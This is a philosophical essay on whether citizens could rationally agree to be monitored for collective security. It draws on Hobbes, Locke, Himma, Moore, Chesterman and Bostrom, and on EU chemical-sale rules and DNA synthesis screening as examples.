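# Trading privacy for collective security: the social-contract argument and the limits set by trust in those who watch

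## What is being traded when privacy is given up for security?

The social-contract argument for monitoring holds that rational citizens could agree to let an authority gather information about them if it does the same to everyone else and this lowers the risk of a disaster. The argument descends from the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, which a post on the Oxford University Politics Blog describes as an attempt to explain why rational individuals would give up some of their freedoms to live in a political society. The newer argument concerns privacy more than freedom in general. Sætra (2022), in *The ethics of trading privacy for security*, treats privacy as a currency that people can exchange for security.

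European law already trades some privacy for security in the sale of certain chemicals. Some ordinary chemicals, such as the fertilizer ammonium nitrate, can also be used in homemade bombs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bars members of the public from buying such chemicals above set concentrations, although a country may issue licences for some of them. A licence-holder must show the seller an identity document and the licence at every purchase. A trade customer, such as a farmer, must give proof of identity, the address and tax number of the business, and the intended use. The seller keeps these details for 18 months and must produce them if inspectors or police ask. A seller may also become suspicious if a customer cannot plausibly explain what the chemical is for or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Once the seller judges a sale suspicious, it has 24 hours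 to tell a national contact point, with the customer's identity if possible.

The people watched are the buyers. The monitor is the state, acting through a licensing authority, an inspectorate and the police, though shopkeepers do much of the work for it. The people protected are all those who might one day be near a bomb. These are mostly the same people in different roles, which makes the arrangement look like an agreement among citizens. Even the shop's staff fall under the public's rules when they use the chemicals privately. But the overlap is imperfect. Farmers are logged when they buy fertilizer, while city commuters who never buy it probably gain at least as much protection without being logged.

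In this debate, monitoring means that an authority systematically collects or inspects information about people. Most writers call it surveillance. Some monitoring covers everyone. Sætra models one of his examples on Total Information Awareness, a US Defense Department programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching for patterns in financial, educational, health and other records. The press exposed it in 2002. In a programme that broad, the people being watched are almost the same as the people being protected.

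### Privacy and security

Informational privacy concerns facts about a person. It is separate from the privacy that American courts discuss in decisions about marriage and contraception. The philosopher Kenneth Himma, in *Privacy Versus Security* (2007), says the right to informational privacy obliges others not to try to obtain certain kinds of information about someone who can reasonably expect to keep it private, unless that person consents or they have some other legitimate authorization. Sætra uses two ideas of privacy, having a space where nobody observes you and controlling information about yourself.

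A person can keep control of her personal information and still lose the ability to go anywhere unobserved. Sætra imagines a compulsory phone app that records every other phone that stays within a metre for 30 seconds, stores the contact on the owner's own device for 14 days and warns her if the other person tests positive for a disease. The government receives only anonymous movement data. No official learns anything about her by name, but the app still records her contacts wherever she goes.

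Accounts differ on why privacy matters. *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent* (2020) ties it to autonomy, the capacity to pursue one's own idea of a good life, and infers that even people who care little for privacy have a stake in it. Others, according to Himma's survey of the literature, stress dignity or the intimacy of personal relationships. A farmer who gives a business address and a tax number gives up little of any of these. The people recorded in Total Information Awareness would have lost much more, so giving up "some privacy" can mean very different losses.

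Himma defines security as a person's interest in the healthy continuation of her own life and her community's. It includes freedom from violent death, from injuries that leave her unable to provide for herself, and from poverty deep enough to threaten health, but not from minor injuries such as a bruised arm. Sætra counts only violence and disease as threats to security, not economic ruin, but unlike Himma he includes the fear of an attack as well as the attack itself.

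Himma argues that security outranks privacy when the two conflict, but not in every case. If it always did, a state would be justified in abolishing privacy altogether for the slightest gain in safety, which he regards as obviously false. He also insists that the conflict be real. The USA PATRIOT Act, the counter-terrorism law that followed the attacks of September 2001, let investigators inspect library records. Himma doubts that this loss of privacy made anyone safer, because he thinks terrorists are too careful to do their research with public library books.

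### Collection, access and use

The monitor can collect information, access it and use it, and an objection to one of these may not apply to the others. Collection happens when the seller copies a passport number into the log, and access happens when a person reads the entry. Use is whatever the authority then does with what it has learned, such as questioning the buyer, revoking a licence or bringing a prosecution.

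In *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, Königs (2022) imagines a perfectly benign state, in which nobody can read the collected data illicitly and officials will only use it to enforce laws justly. He argues that mass collection in such a state would improve security with no obvious downside, and that people should welcome it. He borrows a supporting case from the philosopher Kevin Macnish, in which someone leaves a diary in a coffee shop and a stranger looks after it for half an hour without opening it. It seems odd to say that the owner lost her privacy, even though she lost control of her secrets.

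Königs thinks access is different, because agents who listen to private conversations wrong the speakers even if they are entirely virtuous and have no chance to pass anything on. He admits that this rests on intuition. The use of the information troubles him most, because mass monitoring is a powerful instrument of control and governments are already powerful.

These distinctions matter more now that surveillance is automated. In East Germany roughly one citizen in thirty served as an informer, so mass monitoring meant people prying into other people's lives. Modern systems collect far more, but humans read only a small share of it. Unwanted access still happens. Königs cites reports that employees of the National Security Agency, the main US electronic-intelligence agency, used its tools to spy on their partners. Königs also cites breaches of government and corporate databases that exposed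 the data of 50 million Turks and 223 million Brazilians.

Sætra would dispute that unread data are harmless. He argues that people behave differently when they are observed, whoever or whatever is observing them, and gives the example of a poster showing a pair of eyes, which is enough to reduce antisocial behaviour. This is weak evidence of harm, since less antisocial behaviour is usually a benefit, but it does suggest that people can change their behaviour even when nobody is watching. If people who know they are being logged also avoid lawful things that might look bad in the log, then collecting data does harm even if the data are never read, and Königs's benign state would avoid that harm only if its citizens were convinced that it was benign.

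Sætra also divides observation by when the authority uses it. Some records are used only afterwards, as evidence in a criminal case. What he calls "surveillance proper" is used to stop something before it happens. The chemical regulation has elements of both. Investigators can check the 18-month log after an explosion, while the 24-hour report gives the police a chance to act before one. Preventing a catastrophe requires surveillance proper, which means watching people who have so far done nothing.

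### Why the protection is collective

Himma distinguishes personal security, an interest in one's own safety, from collective security, an interest in the survival of a society where people in general live free of violence. A householder can buy a better lock and keep the benefit at home, but protection against a train bombing or an engineered epidemic is shared. A farmer who shows his passport is no safer on the train than one who would not. Money can buy some personal security without collective security, but someone who has to sit in a safe room while the city riots has organized her whole life around defence, even if she escapes injury. Catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills very many people or wrecks a civilization, is even harder to escape by private means.

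A harmless farmer who declines to give his name when he buys from a shop endangers nobody himself. But if even one shop sells to people who decline, a bomber can buy there without giving his name too.

The market for synthetic DNA has the same structure, with more at stake. Laboratories order strands of DNA online, and methods for rebuilding viruses from them have been public for more than two decades. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* (2026) calls on legislators to make the screening of orders compulsory, arguing that a single bad actor could do outsized harm. Suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards, and on November 5, 2026 the White House issued a firmer policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published a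 week later by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA chain), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals fall outside the rule. NTI notes that a supplier serving only these customers has little reason to bear the cost of screening, and that responsible firms have had to compete against others that skip it. Government-funded scientists therefore submit to checks that only partly close the gap they were meant to close. The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, a 2026 opinion piece by the head of a company, concludes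 that participation must become mandatory. The same problem arises between countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that conditions on access to the American market may spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would.

Universal participation does not guarantee security. A log of buyers, for instance, omits anyone who steals the chemicals, which is presumably why the European rules also require licence-holders to report significant thefts within 24 hours.

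### Trust, trustworthiness and political infrastructure

Everyone in these schemes gives information to a monitor and then has to rely on that monitor. Trust is the belief that the monitor will keep to the agreed purposes and limits, and trustworthiness is the monitor's actual disposition and ability to do so. The definition includes ability because an honest agency with a badly secured database will also let people down.

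People can be wrong in either direction about whether a monitor deserves trust. Königs imagines a completely trustworthy state and admits that the thought of it still makes him uneasy. He attributes this to experience, since no real system has been like that. Trusting a monitor that does not deserve it is more dangerous, because people keep supplying information while the monitor abuses it by using its powers outside the agreed purposes or limits.

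Distrust has practical effects whether or not it is justified. *The Ethics of Biosurveillance* (2021), a study of the monitoring of farms for biosecurity, mentions that the industry lobby group AgForce deleted more than ten years of farm-management data to protect its stakeholders' privacy. The study recommends a social contract with farmers and describes clear communication of the scientific, social and economic case as crucial to building trust. Good communication may well produce trust, but it does not make those who do the monitoring more trustworthy. The study would also let participants opt out if circumstances warrant it. This is a sensible protection for farmers, but it is hard to reconcile with any danger that can spread from a single unmonitored farm.

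A monitor's trustworthiness depends less on the character of its officials than on its political infrastructure, meaning the laws, courts, elections, oversight bodies and free press that constrain it and correct its abuses. The chemical regulation relies on several parts of this infrastructure. It recognises that processing and passing on buyers' data interferes with the right to a private life, and it subjects that processing to the EU's general data-protection law, under which authorities should collect only what a stated purpose requires and should not keep it indefinitely. People who lose a licence can appeal to an "appropriate body", but whether that body is independent depends on national law. The inspectorates that the regulation creates check that sellers follow the rules. Fecc's *SCP Regulation 2019 1148 Additional Guidance on Article 8* (2024), from the European association of chemical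 distributors, gives this checking as one of the log's two purposes; the other is to help the authorities prevent and prosecute bomb-related crime. The inspectorates' job does not include checking the police officers who read the log, so buyers depend on courts, data-protection regulators and journalists for that.

The American DNA policy has weaker backing. It is an executive policy, so a later administration can rewrite it without Congress, and the duties of the standards agency that tests the screening are "subject to the availability of funding".

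### The claims at issue

The argument consists of two claims. The first is that citizens may rationally accept monitoring as part of a collective agreement under which everyone else accepts it too. The second is that trust in the monitor determines how much monitoring they should accept. The acceptable limit is the most monitoring a citizen has good reason to agree to. People's beliefs about whether they can trust the monitor presumably determine how much monitoring they actually tolerate, but whether they have good reason to tolerate it depends on whether those beliefs are sound.

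The first claim also comes in three strengths, which writers on the subject do not always distinguish. The weakest is that citizens *may* accept monitoring, meaning that doing so would be neither foolish nor servile, though an equally sensible person could refuse. The second is that they *would* accept it, which is a prediction about what rational people would choose under stated conditions. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. Königs comes close to this when he calls it irrational to object to perfectly benign monitoring, but no state meets his conditions. The strongest is that citizens are *bound* to accept it, meaning that they would do wrong to refuse, or that the state may go ahead without their agreement. Himma's ranking of rights tends to support this version, because a right that outweighs privacy does so whether or not the person concerned has consented. J. S. Taylor, whom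 Königs quotes, goes furthest and holds that the state should keep all citizens under surveillance everywhere and all the time.

People may trade privacy for security, but it doesn't follow that refusing would be irrational. A homeowner may sell her house at the market price, and she isn't irrational if she keeps it. Even if she would have sold had anyone asked, a buyer who moves in without asking is trespassing. A government that takes its citizens' privacy because they would have agreed to give it up has to explain why its case is different.

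## Why would a rational person agree to be monitored?

The seventeenth-century English philosophers Thomas Hobbes and John Locke both began by imagining life without a government, a "state of nature" with no police or courts, where people have to protect themselves. Hobbes and Locke wanted to explain why people obey rulers, not why they hand over information, but most steps in the argument for monitoring come from their work.

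### What people give up, and on what condition

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), starts from the premise that people are about equally able to kill one another, since "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret plotting or by joining forces. So nobody is strong enough to be safe alone. People also compete for scarce goods and cannot be sure what their neighbours intend, so even a peaceable person may have reason to strike first.

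In the state of nature everyone has a right to everything, and the way out is to give that right up. Hobbes says a man should be willing to do so only "when others are so too", since anyone who disarms alone becomes easy prey, and should keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. Promises are not enough because, as Himma explains, a person in the state of nature does better by cheating whatever others do. If they cheat, she has to cheat to keep up, and if they are honest, cheating gives her an advantage. Hobbes's solution is a common power strong enough to make people keep their word.

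Applied to monitoring, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every citizen is vulnerable to disasters that a few people could prepare in secret.
2. A monitor with information about everyone could prevent some of these disasters.
3. Each citizen would gain more from that protection than she would lose in privacy.
4. A citizen who accepts monitoring alone bears the whole loss and gains almost nothing.
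5. Each citizen therefore has reason to accept monitoring if the others do, and to want an authority that holds everyone to the agreement.

The claim that the monitor could prevent disasters has no real counterpart in Hobbes. When his citizens give up the right to attack their neighbours and keep their word, the neighbours are safer at once. A harmless citizen who gives up her privacy makes nobody safer directly, because she was never going to hurt anyone. Her information helps only because the monitor can't pick out the dangerous people without looking at the harmless ones too. If looking at everyone doesn't help find the dangerous people, her loss of privacy protects nobody.

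### An unlimited ruler or a trustee

Hobbes and Locke disagree about what citizens may do if the authority they have created mistreats them. In Hobbes's account, citizens make their agreement with one another and the sovereign promises them nothing, so mistreating them breaks no promise. They may disobey only to defend their own lives or when the sovereign can no longer protect them. Hobbes allows no other grounds because he thinks that if subjects could decide for themselves when the sovereign had gone too far, they would disagree, with nobody above them to settle the matter, and would soon be fighting again.

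Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), agreed that life without government is "full of fears and continual dangers". But he thought people have rights to life, liberty and property even without a government, and set one up to protect those rights. The government holds its power in trust, as a trustee manages property for its owner. If it turns that power against the people, it forfeits the power and they no longer owe it obedience. Locke thought it much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than of 100,000 separate men. Robert Nozick, a twentieth-century libertarian whose views Himma summarizes, likewise objected that some states are so oppressive that having no state would be better.

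On Hobbes's terms, a monitor that opened people's letters out of curiosity would wrong nobody as long as it kept them safe, but on Locke's it would be breaking its trust. Locke leaves it to the people to judge whether a government has done so, which is harder with monitoring than with most uses of power. Taxpayers notice when a tax goes up, but a phone's owner can't tell when its records are secretly searched. Citizens who want Locke's terms therefore need a way to find out what the monitor is doing, or someone who can find out for them.

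### A bargain among a hundred citizens

A small example shows why the agreement has to be collective. Suppose a society has 100 citizens, and each one who accepts monitoring loses 1 unit of welfare through lost privacy. Each acceptance makes the monitor a little more effective and cuts every citizen's expected loss from disasters by 0.05 units. If *n* citizens accept, each of them has a net gain of 0.05*n* − 1, while those who refuse gain 0.05*n* because the protection covers them too.

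A citizen who accepts monitoring alone gains 0.05 in security and loses 1 in privacy, a net loss of 0.95. If all 100 citizens accept, each gains 5 and loses 1, a net gain of 4.

| Number of others who accept | Her result if she accepts | Her result if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.95 | 0 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 1.55 | 2.50 |
| 99 | 4.00 | 4.95 |

She is better off by 0.95 if she refuses, whatever the others do. The same is true of everyone else, so if they all follow their own interests, nobody accepts and they all end up with 0 instead of 4. Economists call this kind of protection a public good because people who contribute nothing still enjoy it.

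A voluntary scheme doesn't solve the problem. If 21 citizens agreed among themselves to be monitored, each would have a net gain of 0.05. The other 79 would each gain 1.05 without giving up any privacy, and every member would do better by leaving.

The choice changes if monitoring begins only when everyone has agreed to it. A citizen then compares 4 with 0, and she has good reason to sign. But after signing, she could still raise her result from 4 to 4.95 by secretly evading the monitor. To remove the temptation, the expected penalty has to be more than 0.95. If the authorities catch one evader in ten, the penalty itself has to be more than 9.5. It is rational for her to vote for this penalty, even though she might face it herself, because it also keeps the other 99 in the scheme. The citizens could spend up to 4 each on enforcement before the bargain stopped being worth making.

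The calculation assumes that people care only about themselves. A citizen who cared about the others as much as herself would accept monitoring even if nobody else did, because she would lose 0.95 and the other 99 would gain a total of 4.95. Some people are that altruistic, but a scheme that needed everyone to be would be fragile.

Another assumption in the example is that protection grows steadily with each acceptance. But when the sale of bomb-making chemicals is monitored, a single gap can undo much of the benefit. Suppose that the whole benefit of 5 arrives only if all 100 accept. A citizen who expects everyone else to accept now does best by accepting too, since she would lose 4 by refusing. She no longer gains by free-riding, but the scheme is easier to wreck. One person who refuses, whether he is planning an attack or simply dislikes the police, lowers the payoff of each of the other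 99 from 4 to −1. So there is a case for compulsion here too, to stop one person from removing everyone's protection rather than to prevent free-riding.

These numbers are based on the assumptions that monitoring has the same harms and benefits for every citizen, which is seldom true in practice, and that the protection is worth more to each citizen than the privacy she gives up. They also leave out the possibility that the monitor will abuse its powers.

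### Himma's case for ranking security above privacy

Himma argues that people have good reason to value security more than privacy. He begins with ordinary intuitions, such as that a psychologist may reveal a patient's secrets to prevent a murder. He then argues that informational privacy is valuable only as a means to other things. He doesn't hide that his hair is dirty blond, because nobody is likely to use the fact against him. He would care if a genetic risk of disease became known, because an employer might then refuse to hire him. Himma thinks people value staying alive and unhurt as ends in themselves, and that something valued only as a means matters less than the end it serves.

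Even if Himma is right that privacy is valuable only as a means, his argument doesn't quite establish that security outranks it. The argument shows that privacy matters less than whatever it is for, which writers he cites identify as intimacy, autonomy, or control over one's relationships. To rank security above privacy, he would also have to rank it above these. A right to something valuable only as a means can also be fundamental. Himma says this of the right to property, because nobody can derive it from another right such as the right to life, though he still ranks it below the rights to life and liberty.

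Himma next argues from Hobbes and Locke that the classical social contract puts security above privacy, because people in the state of nature submit to an authority mainly for safety. Locke says the chief purpose of government is to protect property, but Himma reads this as a concern for security too, because someone who loses her few possessions in a world of extreme scarcity may well die.

Hobbes's argument concerns people who live in constant fear of violent death and would give up a great deal to escape it. It doesn't show what people who are already fairly safe would give up to be slightly safer. Sætra concludes from the same tradition that it is sometimes legitimate to trade other values for the basic level of security that people need to escape such fear. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he holds that a state that takes more liberty than this requires is coercing its citizens.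 On this reading, Hobbes's argument could justify monitoring that prevents a society from collapsing, but not every measure that makes it marginally safer.

Himma also draws on John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls replaced the state of nature with an imaginary choice he called the original position. In it, self-interested people choose the principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, clever or slow, healthy or ill. They don't know the odds of ending up in any particular place either, so Rawls thought they would follow a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

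Himma defends something like the maximin rule with an example of Russian roulette. If the prize is $100 million and the gun has one bullet and six billion empty chambers, it is rational to play, because driving a car is more dangerous. If the player can't find out how many chambers are empty, it is rational to decline. Himma admits that other writers dispute whether maximin is the only rational strategy under such uncertainty.

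Himma then imagines a law that lets the state secretly inspect some people's library records to fight terrorism. It would be irrational to reject the law if it would save 100,000 lives and slightly change one person's reading habits, but probably irrational to accept it if it would prevent one broken arm and severely change the reading habits of millions. People behind the veil of ignorance don't know which of these is closer to the truth, so they compare the worst cases. They choose the law because being killed by terrorists is worse than the state finding out that they read something embarrassing. Himma admits this is awkward because he doubts that such a law would help. He concludes only that people who know nothing about a measure's effects would presume in favour of security.

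But governments have imprisoned and killed people for what they read, which is worse than embarrassment. Someone behind the veil might turn out to belong to a minority that a future government persecutes, and then the worst outcome with the law is about as bad as the worst outcome without it. Maximin would no longer favour the law. Himma's result therefore depends on the monitor doing nothing very bad with what it learns. Elsewhere he states a similar condition, writing that disclosing private facts to save lives is justified as long as people are protected from any adverse consequences.

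Himma argues that, other things being equal, a security interest outweighs a privacy interest when the two are equally important within their own categories. One person's life therefore outweighs another person's deepest secret. Privacy still wins sometimes, since it would be wrong to reveal the most private information of 1,000 people to save one person from a badly bruised leg. Himma acknowledges that he has no method for deciding which lesser interests are equally important in this sense, or for estimating how likely a measure is to work, and that some of these interests may not be comparable at all.

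Himma also has no way to add up interests across people. He asks whether one life is worth more than the most private information of ten people, or of 100, or of 1,000, and does not answer. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use his argument to defend mass monitoring, which takes some privacy from millions of people for a chance of saving a smaller number of lives. If a programme read the messages of a million people and had one chance in ten of preventing 20 deaths, Himma's ranking wouldn't settle whether it was justified. He shows that privacy is not absolute and should give way when one person's life depends on another's secret, but nearly all the disputed cases are harder than that.

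### Moore on governments as they are

In *Toward Informational Privacy Rights*, a paper from the same 2007 symposium, Moore rejects the view that security trumps privacy. He objects that the view would permit massive violations of privacy for tiny gains in security, but Himma had already ruled that out. His more important objection concerns the people who provide the security. Individuals can't protect themselves alone, so they hand the job to a government, which gains power over them that it can use to undermine both their privacy and their security. Moore writes that there might be little to worry about if the providers were saints.

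Moore answers the plea to "just trust us" with a list of cases. The United States interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Later the FBI, the federal police agency, ran a covert programme called COINTELPRO against American citizens. In March 2007 a Justice Department audit found that the FBI had asked telephone companies for information on more than 3,000 numbers, often without a subpoena and sometimes without even an open investigation. In 2006 the FBI had issued blanket letters to authorize many of these requests retroactively. The people involved may have meant well, but Moore quotes Justice Louis Brandeis's warning that well-meaning zealots are the greatest danger to liberty.

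Moore also borrows Locke's joke that people who accept an absolute ruler take care to avoid harm from polecats and foxes, but think it safe to be devoured by lions. A citizen who fears terrorists and gives the state unchecked power to find them may be making the same mistake. In *Privacy, Security, and Government Surveillance*, Moore (2011) later sets out the view that criminals and terrorists are nowhere near as dangerous as governments, and concludes that we have "good reason to pause" before we trade privacy for security.

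Moore is right that a history of abuse is a poor basis for trust. But his examples don't show how often monitoring leads to abuse, or whether it harmed more people than it protected. They also come from a country whose auditors, courts and newspapers eventually exposed much of the abuse. They are therefore stronger evidence against trusting officials without checks than against monitoring with good checks.

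Moore would allow some searches, provided the police show probable cause, meaning solid grounds for suspecting a particular person or place, and a judge then approves a warrant. He also wants what he calls "sunlight" provisions, which would make the warrant and the reasons for it public. The police must prove more when a search is more intrusive and less when the threat is greater. If an officer has good evidence that someone will commit a murder tomorrow at a suspect's house, a warrant is justified.

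These rules suit an investigation of a known suspect, but not monitoring meant to find an unknown attacker among millions of people, because the authorities will never have evidence against most of them. Moore makes an exception for searches on public transport and at large gatherings, partly because people consent to them by turning up. Someone who objects to a bag search at a ballgame can watch it on television instead. Flying is less of a free choice, so he wants stronger reasons for intrusive searches at airports. It is hard to see how his exception could extend to a programme that monitored everyone's telephone.

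### Chesterman's new contract

The international lawyer Simon Chesterman, by contrast, assumes that the state will collect the information whatever its critics say. He set out this view in a 2011 book and summarized it in a talk, Carnegie Council's *One Nation Under Surveillance* (2011). Terrorists operate inside the countries they attack, so intelligence agencies increasingly gather information at home. The technology for collecting and storing data keeps improving, and the public seems to accept it. Chesterman therefore wants the debate to move from whether governments should collect information to how they may use it.

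Chesterman calls the result a social contract. Hobbes's citizens gave up their right to use force, while Chesterman's give the state access to information in return for "a measure of increased security" and the conveniences of modern life. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, had used the phrase to mean that the agency should obey the law and keep the trust of the American people. Chesterman objects that this describes a fiduciary relationship, in which a vulnerable party trusts another to act for it, rather than a contract, in which two parties negotiate the terms. Locke would probably have wanted both, since his citizens agree among themselves to form a society and then entrust power to a government they can dismiss.

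Chesterman attaches three conditions:

- **The power must be public.** Citizens should know that an agency exists and should argue about its limits through politics, and the state should not hand its intelligence powers to private contractors.
- **The power must be legal.** A law should establish each agency and define what it may do, which also protects the agency from politicians who want to misuse it.
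- **Accountability must be sensitive to consequences.** Warrants for individual searches make little sense when the state watches whole populations, so the rules should concentrate on what officials do with the information.

His own evidence shows that a law alone is not enough. Britain passed an act in 2000 to regulate investigatory powers. At first eight agencies used those powers, most of them in the security services, but within a couple of years about 800 did, including local councils. Officials in Dorset followed Jenny Paton and her three children for three weeks and obtained her telephone records because they wrongly suspected that she had lied about her address to get a daughter into a good school.

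Chesterman also argues for watching everyone instead of picking out groups. He thinks many Americans tolerated intrusive powers after 2001 because they were fairly sure that the authorities would use them on other people. Universal monitoring prevents free-riding, as in the example of the hundred citizens, and for Chesterman it also ensures that those who approve the monitoring have to live with it.

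Christopher Slobogin, who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2013, liked the principles but doubted that governments would follow them. He pointed out that most of the reforms Chesterman describes came from journalists' work and few from official oversight. He also worried that routine secret monitoring could erode trust in government even if nobody misused the data. He thought the contract could still be acceptable on two further conditions. First, a truly representative elected body must authorize the monitoring on the understanding that its own members will be subject to it. Second, officials may use the information only to prevent or prosecute serious threats, a limit that would have protected Jenny Paton, and must face significant penalties if they break this rule.

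A less friendly review, Times Higher Education's *One Nation Under Surveillance*, complained that the new social contract is "neither new, nor a contract". The second objection is more damaging, because if the state is going to collect the information anyway, citizens are not trading it for anything and cannot hold out for better terms. Chesterman's conditions may still be good rules for a monitor, but that would not depend on anyone having agreed to them.

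### Has anyone agreed?

Consent can mean three different things here, and each supports a different conclusion.

**Actual consent** is agreement a person has really given. A man who signs an application for a licence to buy restricted chemicals has consented to the checks the form describes. This is the only kind of consent that plainly binds people. Moore holds that if the person being watched has agreed to it, the other considerations no longer matter. But no state has ever asked all its citizens one by one whether they accept monitoring. A vote comes closer, and Locke held that people who join a society accept the decisions of its majority, but this argument depends on their having agreed to join. People also can't consent to monitoring they don't know about. When President George W. Bush secretly allowed the National Security Agency to monitor Americans' international calls without warrants,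 no citizen could have consented.

**Tacit consent** is agreement that we infer from conduct. Locke thought that anyone who enjoys a government's protection tacitly agrees to obey its laws, even if he owns no land there and is only travelling freely on the highway. Justice Harvard's *Lecture 8*, a page from a Harvard philosophy course, explains that this is how Locke can say people consent to taxes they voted against. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language has no real choice about leaving his country. He wrote that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

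Chesterman relies on consent when he says that people give their privacy away rather than having it taken from them. Nobody has to own a mobile phone, use a credit card or fly, he says, although he admits that opting out is very hard. For his argument to work, people would have to know that using a phone exposes them to the state and have a reasonable alternative to using one. A football supporter who opens her bag at the gate meets both conditions, but someone who needs a phone to keep her job doesn't meet the second.

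People's conduct shows tacit consent to monitoring only if they are free to opt out, and the easier it is to leave, the more staying in shows that they agree. But collective security depends on nearly everyone taking part, and the people the monitor most wants to watch have the strongest reason to leave, so making it easy to opt out would sacrifice much of the security. A government that prevents this by making it hard to leave loses most of the evidence that anyone agreed. Tacit consent can therefore probably justify monitoring in particular places that people can avoid, but it does little to justify a system that works only because nobody can avoid it.

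Rawls's argument and the example of the hundred citizens both rest on **hypothetical consent**, meaning what rational people would agree to. This avoids the problem of the missing signatures. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, which seems right if the aim is to show that people have bound themselves. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because he would surely agree, but if he is awake, she has to ask him first. Citizens are like the patient who is awake, because a government can put its plans to them in an election or a public debate.

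Hypothetical consent can give citizens reasons to support the scheme. If each citizen would come out ahead by 4, someone who supports it is neither foolish nor servile, and someone who opposes it should explain which of the numbers she disputes. She may have a good answer, because the result depends on the example's assumptions, including that the monitor takes exactly as much privacy as the citizens agreed to give and uses what it learns only to protect them. If she expects the monitor to do more than that, she stands to lose more than 1, and if she stands to lose more than 5, she would be right to refuse even if everyone else had agreed.

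## How does the risk of catastrophe change the bargain?

In the example of the hundred citizens, universal monitoring gave each citizen 5 units of security, and anyone who stood to lose more than that was right to refuse. The size of that benefit depends on which disasters monitoring can prevent. Terrorists with ordinary weapons kill few people compared with a war or a pandemic, so most citizens gain little from extra protection against them. If a few people could destroy a city or start a pandemic, citizens would gain far more from protection and might accept monitoring they would otherwise reject.

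In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one by luck rather than care.

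### Easy nuclear weapons

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the physicists it dismissed would have guessed why, and it could not have confiscated all the glass and metal in the country. Sooner or later extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

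Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

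Bostrom calls the way the world is governed now the "semi-anarchic default condition". States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. There is also no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. This is a partial version of Hobbes's state of nature, because there is no common power over states and the one over citizens can't stop all of them. People also have very different motives. Most look after their own interests to a large degree, but a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

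A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few people would very probably devastate civilization. A more destructive attack can create this vulnerability even if it is harder to carry out. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities will probably survive. If they can instead use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilization probably won't last more than a few years.

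The case for monitoring citizens rests mainly on Type-1 vulnerabilities. Monitoring would do little about another danger Bostrom discusses, weapons that reward whichever state strikes first. He thinks it could even make such weapons more dangerous, because governments with firm control at home have fought the bloodiest wars.

### Why punishment is not enough

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion, that would be more than 8,000 people. The hundred citizens could keep each other honest with a penalty because each of them wanted to come out ahead. A penalty does not deter someone willing to die for the sake of the destruction, even if the police are certain to catch every attacker. The monitor therefore has to find these people while they are still preparing.

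The monitor also has to find nearly all of the 8,000. Suppose each makes one attempt and the monitor stops 99.9% of them, so that eight succeed. If the weapon destroys one city at a time, the world loses eight cities and civilization survives. If the weapon is a pathogen that can kill billions, the monitor has to stop every attempt, and to have a 99% chance of doing so it can miss no more than about one in 800,000. Bostrom points out that even well-run states have not eliminated murder.

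A single country that refuses to monitor its people could undo the protection that monitoring provides elsewhere. If that country has 1% of the world's people, about 80 of the 8,000 already live there, and others have a reason to move there. A pathogen released there would spread to countries that monitor everyone. Protection then depends on the least monitored place, as it did in the version of the bargain where one refusal deprived all hundred citizens of the benefit.

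Bostrom accepts that a state that refused to monitor its people, even to honor a constitutional guarantee of privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community". He therefore thinks that some dangers would require a global authority able to compel states, as well as police forces able to stop individuals. He adds that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single dominant superpower could impose the arrangement on everyone else. That would not be much of a social contract, because people in the refusing country would lose their privacy to meet other people's needs, whether or not they had agreed.

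### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive monitoring with an imagined "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors, which include most rooms and vehicles.

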